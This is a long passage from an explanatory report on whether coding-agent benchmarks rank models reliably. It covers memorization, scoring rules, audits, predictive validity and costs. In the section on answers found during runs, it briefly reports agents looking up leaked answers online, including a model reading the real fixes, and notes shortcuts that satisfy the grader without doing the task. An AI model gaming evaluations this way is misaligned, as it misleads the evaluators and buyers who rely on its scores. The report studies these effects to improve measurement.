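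OpenAI's probing shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this helped each one. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tried to measure how much older models had memorized. They gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from seven other popular Python projects, the best models named the right file for only a little over half. The difference remained when they left out bug reports that mentioned a file path.

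They also gave models the code just before each edited section and asked them to continue it. The table shows how often at least one section of a fix matched the original exactly:

| Model | Tasks with an exact match |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% |

These figures suggest that Opus 4 remembered more than Sonnet 4, which matters when comparing them. But some edits are only a line or two long, and a better programmer would also guess more of them. A related test provides stronger evidence. Liang and colleagues deleted whole functions and had models rewrite them. About 35% of Opus 4's five-token sequences matched the real code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on mostly newer tasks from the same projects. General programming skill should have helped about equally on both sets.

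Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested more recent models by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. All the models ran in mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
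| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |

GPT-5.4 mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 points behind. Both gaps could be due to chance, so this doesn't establish a reversal, but the two models' scores fell by different amounts, which is how a reversal could happen.

The drops may not be entirely due to memory, because the renaming could also make names less informative, such as by turning Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`. To check whether the disguise made tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 with or without it. That is weak evidence, because a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks. The number of steps is more convincing. The disguise made GPT-5.4 mini take 76% more steps on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the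 new tasks, which suggests that the model normally navigates the older projects partly from memory.

### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access can look up an answer that its model never saw in training. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six sets of medical questions. They checked the logs for links to sites that host benchmarks, pages that repeated the question, and pages that also gave the answer. On one older set, Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of a group of those questions correctly, compared with 84.4% when its searches had turned up only suspicious links. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

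The study did not test whether the leaks changed the agents' ranking. They would have little effect on it if every agent searched equally often and found the same pages. But the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the real fixes on SWE-bench Pro suggest that agents differ in how much they search. Other unintended shortcuts, meaning any way to satisfy the grader without doing the task, probably also help the models that explore their surroundings most.

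Cutting off the internet prevents this kind of lookup, but it isn't always appropriate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that when agents work on the live web, finding information is part of the ability under test. It recommends dating the tasks and answers so that evaluators can tell when they have changed.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule can change how models rank even when the tasks are sound and no model has seen them before. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, all running in the OpenHands harness, on two benchmarks that ask agents to make programs faster. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently.

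One of the benchmarks, GSO, counts a task as solved only if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. The other, SWE-fficiency, gives partial credit. For each task it calculates r, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, and then combines the N tasks with a harmonic mean:

score = N / [1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N]

The lowest value allowed for r is 0.001. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and got this minimum on the other would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33 instead of 1.

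A failed attempt counts as no speedup, so r is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. Failing a task that the expert made 500 times faster therefore adds 500 to the denominator, while failing one that the expert made twice as fast adds only 2. A model's rank can depend more on which tasks it fails than on how many. For each of the eight models, the worst ten tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator.

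Chen, Sun and colleagues then raised the minimum r to 0.5 and rescored the same outputs, with these results for five of the models:

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with the higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.6 under the official scoring rule but loses to it when the same runs are scored with the higher minimum of 0.5. The higher minimum seems better for judging typical performance, since Opus 4.6 wrote faster code than the expert on 258 tasks, compared with 212 for Opus 4.5. But 0.5 is an arbitrary choice, and a company that can't tolerate an occasional very slow program may prefer a harsh penalty.

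### How far faulty tasks explain the results at the top

The top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. Liu and colleagues found that difficulty explains this better than faulty tests do. Before any of these systems existed, human reviewers had estimated how long each task would take. They put 49% of the solved tasks at under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the failed ones, and expected a third of the failed tasks to take more than an hour.

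This evidence is indirect, since a task can be both hard and faulty. The 14% is about seven supposedly quick tasks that no leading system solves, and those would be worth inspecting for faults. The finding also doesn't show that the other 164 tasks, which determine the order of the top ten, are sound.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization by checking whether the leading systems did better on older tasks, and found no detectable effect. However, SWE-bench came out in 2023, so even its newest tasks were public long before the leading systems of 2025, and a model could have seen all of them.

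### New tasks, log reading and grader checks

Private or newly written tasks are the best protection against memorization, but they don't guarantee good tests, as SWE-bench Pro showed. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, rather than adapting old code changes. Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, so a reasonable compromise is to publish a sample and let independent reviewers see the rest.

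Logs reveal faults that the task files alone don't, such as a download that no longer works. Across eight benchmarks, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found major faults in 8.5% more of the tasks when the auditing model could also read recorded runs. On average, only about half of the major faults found from logs also showed up as major in an audit of the task files, so it's worth auditing both. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, audited 50 complex biology tasks with language models for less than $15.

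Evaluators should also run the grader several times on a solution they know to be correct. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran the expert solutions from three speed benchmarks three times on each of four types of machine. On SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup every time, compared with 11 of 140 on SWE-Perf. A typical SWE-Perf solution changed the running time by 0.03%, far too little to measure reliably.

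### An audit order for a set of logs

Someone who has the logs from a comparison of two models can check the tasks and grading in this order:

1. Run the grader several times on the reference solutions and on the unchanged starting files. The reference solutions should always pass and the unchanged files should always fail. Set aside any task that breaks this rule, for both models.
2. List the discordant tasks. In the earlier example of models A and B, this reduces the work from 500 tasks to 70.
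3. Read the failed run on each discordant task next to the instructions and the test that it failed. Mark the task as faulty if a competent person could not have known what the test required. Hide the models' names first, to avoid favoring one of them.
4. Read the successful run too. Look for answers that came from the web or the project's later history, and for exact details that the agent had no way to know. Check whether the solution does what the task asked, even though it passed.
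5. Remove the faulty tasks for both models and repeat McNemar's test. If 12 of the 70 turn out to be faulty and A had won 10 of them, A's lead falls from ten tasks to two.
6. If the benchmark gives partial credit or weights its tasks, rescore the same runs under another reasonable rule. If the order changes, report both results and say which rule fits the intended use.

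## Testing whether a ranking predicts other benchmarks and real work

Even after all of these checks, an evaluator knows only how the models rank on one set of tasks. A company choosing an agent for its own accounting software also needs to know whether the model that ranks first on SWE-bench Verified would do best there. That depends on the benchmark's predictive validity, which is how well its ranking of models predicts their ranking on other tasks or in real use.

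Researchers test a benchmark's predictive validity by ranking the same models on it and again on hidden tasks of the same kind, a different benchmark or actual work. There is plenty of evidence on how well rankings predict other benchmarks, but not much on how well they predict actual work.

### Comparing two orders

Suppose five models take a benchmark and then attempt a large sample of real jobs:

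| Model | Benchmark score | Success on real jobs |
|---|---|---|
| V | 80% | 52% |
| W | 75% | 55% |
| X | 70% | 41% |
| Y | 60% | 33% |
| Z | 50% | 24% |

Every model does 20 to 29 points worse on the real jobs than on the benchmark, so the benchmark is a poor guide to success rates. Its ranking is nearly right, though, with only V and W changing places. The ranking is mostly enough for choosing among the five models, but deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised requires knowing its success rate.

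Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

V and W each moved one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

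Kendall's τ instead counts pairs of models. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Ndzomga points out that the share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1)/2. Spearman's ρ has no exact conversion, but if scores follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.3 means that about 60% of pairs are in the same order, 0.7 means about 75% and 0.9 means about 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

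Neither measure shows where in the ranking the mistakes are. If Y and Z had changed places instead of V and W, ρ would still be 0.9, but a buyer who wanted the best model would have chosen correctly. With so few models, a high ρ can also occur by chance. Five models have 120 possible orders, and five of those give a ρ of at least 0.9, so a random order would match the benchmark this well about 4% of the time.

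### Hidden tasks of the same kind

A benchmark should at least predict results on new tasks like its own. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a competition that tested this. The 149 registered teams built agents for industrial maintenance jobs such as diagnosing faults in chillers and writing work orders. Teams changed the prompts that produce a plan in the planning track, and the code that carries out the plan in the execution track. The organizers scored each track on 11 public tasks, then on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment that the public tasks had not covered.

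All the teams had to use LLaMA-3-70B, so the competition ranks prompts and software rather than models. It is still a useful test of whether a ranking on known tasks carries over to hidden ones.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

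In planning, the average score fell by 11 points, but the hidden ranking partly matched the public one. In execution, the average hardly changed, but the public ranking did not help predict the hidden one. Part of the drop in planning may be a selection effect, because the organizers used each team's best public submission, and the best of several attempts is often a lucky one.

The execution result is weak evidence. With 13 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, and the 95% interval for this one runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. The scores were also coarse. The 13 teams had only five different public scores, and with 11 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points. The team that led the public execution ranking fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, a difference of only three tasks (from 8 to 5).

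Noisy tests make two orders look less alike than they really are. If both tests have limited reliability, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If each 11-task test had a reliability of 0.3, the measured correlation between them would be only about 0.3 even if the true rankings were identical. The planning result is firmer because a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams is too high to be luck.

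The competition's final ranking also depended on its scoring formula. One component was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added almost nothing. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) use the competition to argue that evaluators should judge agents by predictive validity rather than average score. They propose three tests, in order of increasing difficulty: holding back some tasks at random, holding back a whole category (for example, ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps), and rewording the tasks without changing their meaning. They would consider their concern about leaderboards unfounded if the rank correlation reached 0.85 in at least two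 of the tests.

That threshold is too strict for short benchmarks. If each benchmark has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect underlying match would give a correlation of only about 0.7, so their concern would appear justified when it wasn't. They do call the execution result "suggestive only" and the evidence for their position thin. The tests are still worth running, and an evaluator who has the results for each task can do the two that hold back tasks without running the models again.

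### Other benchmarks

Agreement between agent benchmarks varies a lot. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues cite Exgentic, an analysis of six dissimilar benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. By the bell-curve conversion, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.32 would order about 61% of pairs of systems the same way, and two with a correlation of 0.85 about 83%. Exgentic concluded that current agents fit particular kinds of task and don't generalize well.

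Rankings agree more across broader collections of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared rankings on benchmarks of math, coding, reasoning and other skills, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, although one passage of Epoch AI's write-up swaps the two figures. Hardy and colleagues' adjusted HAL ranking agreed about as well with outside agent benchmarks.

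This agreement has led researchers to look for a single general ability behind most scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for one in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which runs every model in one harness. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting separately. Zhu applied factor analysis, which estimates a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

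Zhu then held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of agentic or professional work, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ²-Bench, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81%. The gain was larger than expected by chance with the linear methods that predicted best, but it disappeared with methods based on decision trees. A buyer who knew only a model's average on other benchmarks could therefore predict its score on a new agent benchmark fairly well.

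The test was somewhat generous because the 11 predictors included the other three agentic or professional benchmarks. It was also generous because the same model could appear at one reasoning setting in the data used to build the prediction and at another in the data used to check it.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data came from Artificial Analysis too, so this is not independent confirmation.

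### Why broad comparisons look more predictive

Much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general ability plus something specific to that benchmark. If general ability has variance G across the models and the specific part has variance S, the correlation between two benchmarks is

G / (G + S)

Let S be 1. If the models span several years, G might be 4, and the correlation is 0.8. Among this year's best models G might be only 0.5, and the correlation between the same two benchmarks falls to 0.33.

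Epoch AI cites this as a reason to be cautious about its own figures. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the right order. In Zhu's data, release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the agentic and professional scores. Most buyers already know that newer models tend to be better and want help choosing between models released within a few months of each other.

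Release date doesn't explain everything. After Zhu adjusted every score for it, the largest factor still accounted for 59.6% of the shared variation. That share was lower than before the adjustment, but how much it fell is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point increase to a 33-point drop.

An older analysis suggests that the rest is partly a difference between types of skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, and found that one component explained about half the variation. A much weaker component separated models good at agent tasks from models good at math and vision. The five models highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was the lowest. This component was only borderline significant, and the analysis relied on estimates for many missing scores, but it is a reason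 not to choose an agent by its math scores.

*AgentVQA* (2026), a test of agents that work from images, also suggests that results on similar tasks predict each other better. Its rank correlations with three benchmarks of ordinary question answering were 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44. Across 12 models, the correlation between its spatial-planning tasks and the physical tasks of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, was 0.895. That figure comes from one of several pairings, so it may slightly overstate the relationship.

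The Epoch AI post on "Claudiness" offers two explanations for why benchmarks agree. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, in which case a lead on a benchmark should carry over even to unusual work. Or the skills may be separate, and benchmarks may agree because the leading developers work on all the skills their customers want. In that case, a lead might not carry over to work that no developer has trained for. The post treats the Claude component as slight evidence for separate skills. More correlations between well-known benchmarks can't settle the question, because developers aim to do well on all of them. Settling it requires results from work that developers did not have in mind.

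### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested how well SWE-bench Verified scores match the judgment of maintainers, the people who run software projects. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) and said whether they would merge each one. Five models had written the patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, all in the same harness.

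The reviewers did not know who had written each patch, though some may have guessed. METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points lower than the scores from SWE-bench's tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the original problem.

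The standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the adjusted gap, because METR's intervals leave out the 68% baseline's own standard error of about 7 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, since in a small check the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on only one of 27 tasks. METR told reviewers not to require the new tests that a project would normally expect with a patch, which favored the models.

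METR doesn't argue that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

The order of the models also changed, but the evidence for this is much weaker. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The table also shows how many of each model's patches passed the tests and went to the maintainers in the main analysis.

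| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both rankings, but GPT-5 drops from second to a tie for last. Of the ten pairs of models, six keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie. The rank correlation is about 0.46.

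The maintainers' time horizons are only a few minutes apart, and METR warns that such estimates are unstable because the tasks vary too little in length. GPT-5 had one more passing patch than Opus 4, so the tests hardly separated the two. GPT-5's fall below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had ten fewer passing patches, is more surprising. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. SWE-bench's tests don't check code quality, so this is a plausible reason for a real change in order, but confirming it would take more patches.

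The gap may also be growing, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. All five models are now old, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better.

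### A benchmark of developers' own requests

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built a benchmark called Harvest from requests that its developers had typed into a coding assistant. The researchers matched each request to the code change that followed, undid the change in Meta's current code, and had a new agent attempt the same request. Tests decide whether the agent succeeded, as on SWE-bench. An automated process removed requests that no test could check or that pointed to the solution, leaving 132 tasks.

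These tasks differ a lot from SWE-bench's. Nearly half are in Hack, a programming language that Meta developed, and fewer than a fifth are in Python. More of them involve adding features or reorganizing code than fixing bugs. The developers often used internal names without explaining them, or told the agent to copy the approach in another file.

Five models attempted every task three times. Jha and colleagues report a range of 42.9% to 58.2%, and Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?* gives more of the individual scores:

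| Model | Harvest |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | between the top three and Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9% |

The top three models scored within about one and a half tasks of each other, and Jha and colleagues say differences this small should not decide which model a company uses. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind.

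The broad order is what a buyer would expect from public rankings, with three recent flagship models ahead of an older mid-sized model and a small one. The near-tie at the top also has a parallel on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.7% and 74.8% in the Terminus-KIRA harness. This comparison is only partial, because Jha and colleagues compare the tasks in Harvest and SWE-bench, not their rankings of models. A proper test would need public scores for the same five models in one harness.

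A public benchmark score can be too high or too low as a forecast of how a model will do on a particular company's real requests. Opus 4.6 solved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the chart that Willison reproduced, but 58.2% on Harvest. GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% on Harvest, higher than the 50.5% that CAIS measured on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus 2. These comparisons are rough because the harnesses differ.

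Harvest also leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. Every task comes from a single request that led to a code change the developer accepted and merged, so the benchmark has no requests on which the assistant failed outright or needed several rounds of correction. A model similar to the one inside Meta's assistant might have an advantage on tasks selected this way. Harvest measures success only by whether the code passes the tests, so its scores can't show whether Meta's reviewers would have accepted the new code.

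The harness also affected scores here. A harness with about three times as many tools as the basic one scored higher. Giving the agent files of notes about Meta's code raised the basic harness's score by 6.4 points but did not raise the score of the one with more tools.

### Live trials, accepted changes and user preferences

Few field studies compare several models, and most of those concern short code suggestions rather than agents. *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows programmers two suggestions in their editor and records which one they choose. It reports that its ranking of ten models had a rank correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the fixed coding benchmarks it examined, and 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people also vote for the answer they prefer.

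This may be a sign that benchmarks miss what programmers want, as is often assumed, but the samples are too small to tell. With eight to ten shared models, a measured correlation of 0.1 is consistent with true values from about −0.6 to +0.7, and one of 0.62 with values from about zero to 0.9.

Other studies of code generation fall between these extremes. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which also ranks models by users' votes, had a correlation of 0.68 with the Chatbot Arena coding ranking and 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a fixed Python benchmark. Its correlation with WebDev Arena, a ranking for web development, rose from 0.50 to 0.68 when the comparison used only BigCodeArena's web tasks. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) tests models on code edits that real users asked for. Its scores had a correlation of 0.32 with SWE-bench scores across 17 models, but with so few models, the true correlation could be zero or fairly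 strong.

A low correlation with votes doesn't prove that a benchmark is wrong, because votes don't always reflect which code works. A programmer choosing between two suggestions may prefer the shorter or more familiar one without knowing which has a bug.

Live trials of a product avoid that problem by measuring what users do. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared offline benchmark results with live trials for 20 candidate models and found no statistically significant relationship. The candidates were successive attempts at one product's model and were probably close in quality, which is when a benchmark is least likely to predict their order. In one trial, hiding suggestions that the user had already ignored cut dismissed suggestions by 22.4% without any change to the model. Live results can therefore depend at least as much on the rest of the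 product as on the model.

The largest body of field data on agents consists of pull requests, which are code changes submitted to a project for review. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites research on 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote in 61,000 projects. The projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while leading systems score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

These figures are weak evidence of which model is best. People choose which agent to use and what to ask of it, so an agent with a low acceptance rate may get harder jobs or submit to stricter projects. Projects may also have accepted some changes only after a person corrected them. A fair comparison would assign similar jobs to different models at random, then review all the work in the same way. None of these studies does this for agents and also compares the results with a leaderboard.

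In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review that draws on 164 scholarly works, Jarmak (2026) likewise advises testing whether results on a public benchmark hold for a large company's code.

### Why an order may not carry over

Real work has several difficulties that some models could plausibly handle better than others, and these can change the order.

Requests in real work are often vague. A SWE-bench task usually describes a bug in enough detail for a stranger to understand it, while a Meta developer might just say that a search filter is broken and should work like the one in another file. With such a vague request, an agent that investigates or asks a sensible question could beat one that is better at writing code from a full description. Most coding benchmarks give no credit for a good question because they don't include a user who can answer it.

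On private code, an agent gets no advantage from having seen the project in training, and it has to learn the company's tools and vocabulary during the run.

Human feedback can reverse a ranking based on first attempts. Suppose one model solves 60% of jobs on the first attempt and repairs 30% of its failures after feedback, for a total of 72%. Another solves 55% at first but repairs 60% of its failures, for a total of 82%. A benchmark with one attempt and no feedback would rank the first model higher, although the second is better for anyone who plans to review the work and send it back.

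Reviewers require things that tests don't check, such as readable code and consistency with the rest of the project, and their standards differ between organizations. The gap METR found between test scores and adjusted acceptance was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest.

Finally, a pass rate counts all failures equally, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose a solved job is worth 1, a failure that someone notices at once is worth 0, and a hidden error is worth −5. An agent that solves 65% of jobs and leaves hidden errors in 8% averages 0.65 − 0.40, or 0.25 per job. An agent that solves 60% and leaves hidden errors in 3% averages 0.60 − 0.15, or 0.45, which is nearly twice as much despite the lower pass rate. A company that works with medical records or payments might set the value of a hidden error far below −5.

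### How far a large gap carries over

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that large gaps between models usually persist. If general ability explains most of the differences between models, a model that is far ahead on one reasonable test is unlikely to be behind on another. The best evidence is how well Zhu could predict scores on one benchmark from scores on the others. METR and Meta's results also fit. Sonnet 4.5 stayed first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed last under maintainer review, and Harvest separated the flagship models from the small one.

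A simple model shows how much the size of the gap matters. Suppose scores on the benchmark and on real work follow bell curves with correlation r, and M₁ leads M₂ on the benchmark by k standard deviations of the models' scores. The chance that M₁ is also better at the real work is

P(same order) = Φ(r × k / √[2(1 − r²)])

| Lead on the benchmark | Strong correlation (r = 0.75) | Weak correlation (r = 0.35) |
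|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 58% | 53% |
| 1 | 79% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% |

If scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 8 points, a 2-point lead is a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if the scores correlate strongly with performance on real work, using that lead to predict which model will do better is barely more accurate than flipping a coin. A 16-point lead is a good predictor if the benchmark resembles the work, but if the correlation is weak, the leader still has a 30% chance of doing worse.

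It is hard to know which column applies. Correlations near 0.75 come mostly from comparing benchmarks with each other, across models of very different ages. For real work, the measured correlations range from about zero to 0.7, with wide error bars, and most are for tasks simpler than those agents do. The defenders are probably right when a current flagship model is compared with a small model from two years ago. Their case is much weaker for two flagship models released in the same season, even if one clearly leads on a particular benchmark. Those models differ less in general ability, so the lead is more likely to reflect a skill that the benchmark happens to test.

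## Running a comparison for one's own decision

An organization choosing between similar models may learn more from a small test on its own work than from public rankings, because the test only has to cover one kind of work and one or two harnesses. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that covers both AI developers and companies deploying AI. The draft divides an evaluation into setting objectives and choosing tasks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

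### Stating the decision and pricing a failure

A question has to be more specific than "Which model is best?" to be testable. For example, "Which of these two models should fix routine bugs in our billing software, with an engineer reviewing each fix?" is specific enough to determine which tasks to sample, what counts as success and how much harm a failure would do.

Suppose model A solves 60% of such jobs at $3 an attempt, and model B solves 50% at $1. The cost per solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate:

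A: $3 / 0.60 = $5

B: $1 / 0.50 = $2

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines this measure for a single problem as the expected cost of retrying until the model succeeds. That assumes the attempts are independent, but a model will never solve some tasks, however often it tries. For a set of tasks, it is safer to read the figure as total spending divided by the number of tasks solved.

B looks much cheaper, but the measure ignores what happens after a failure. If an engineer then has to do the job by hand, at a cost of $40, the expected cost of each task is

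cost per task = cost of an attempt + (1 − pass rate) × cost of a failure

A: $3 + 0.40 × $40 = $19

B: $1 + 0.50 × $40 = $21

A is now the better choice. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call the cost of a failure the "price of error". When it is uncertain, they suggest calculating the best model for a range of values:

| Cost of a failure | A, per task | B, per task |
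|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3 | $1 |
| $10 | $7 | $6 |
| $20 | $11 | $11 |
| $40 | $19 | $21 |
| $100 | $43 | $51 |

The organization therefore only needs to know whether a failure costs more or less than $20.

A more expensive agent can be worth using even when a failure costs only a few dollars. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the most accurate of four agent systems solved 76.7% of 300 tasks at $0.52 per attempt, and the cheapest solved 65.7% at $0.10. The accurate one cost over four times as much per solved task ($0.68 compared with $0.16), but it saves money overall once a failure costs more than about $3.80, which is seven minutes of work at the average US wage that Sun and colleagues used.

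Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than running the model. Their experiments used math questions, which are much cheaper to attempt than agent tasks, so the conclusion may not always hold for agents, though it probably does wherever a failure takes up a professional's time.

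A costs $2 more per attempt and each failure costs $40, so A is worth the extra money only if its pass rate is higher by more than 2/40, or 5 percentage points. The organization should set this margin before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust it to favor a preferred model.

### Sampling tasks from real work

The simplest source of tasks is finished work, which Meta used for Harvest. An organization can draw a random sample of recent jobs, keep its staff's original wording, and restore the files to their state before the work began. The sample should include jobs that went badly, which Harvest left out. The agent must not have access to the finished version.

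When work has no automatic test, the people who normally review it can grade it without knowing which model produced it.

Tasks of medium difficulty are the most efficient for ranking models, but a sample of only these tasks gives the wrong pass rate for the cost calculation. If most real jobs are easy, both models will fail less often than they did in the test, and the more expensive one may not be worth its price. The evaluator can either sample tasks in the same mix of difficulty as the real work or weight the results to match that mix.

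### Choosing the harness

An organization that has settled on a harness should test the models in that harness. One that is still free to choose should compare combinations of model and harness, because the harness can affect cost even when it hardly affects the pass rate.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to about 40 times:

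| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Vats and Golev recommend choosing a combination by its pass rate within a budget for tokens and time. That is sensible, but the 40-fold figure probably overstates the difference in cost. Goose's total with Qwen averages only about 750 tokens per turn, or roughly a page of text. A harness normally resends its instructions and the history on every turn, which would take far more tokens, so Goose's count may omit most of the resent text. The counts for the other two harnesses include it, even the part that the provider has cached (stored from an earlier call) and may bill at a discount. *SecProbe* (2026), a security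 benchmark, lists cached input for GPT-5.6 Luna at a tenth of the normal price. Vats and Golev counted tokens in the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many per solved task as OpenHands.

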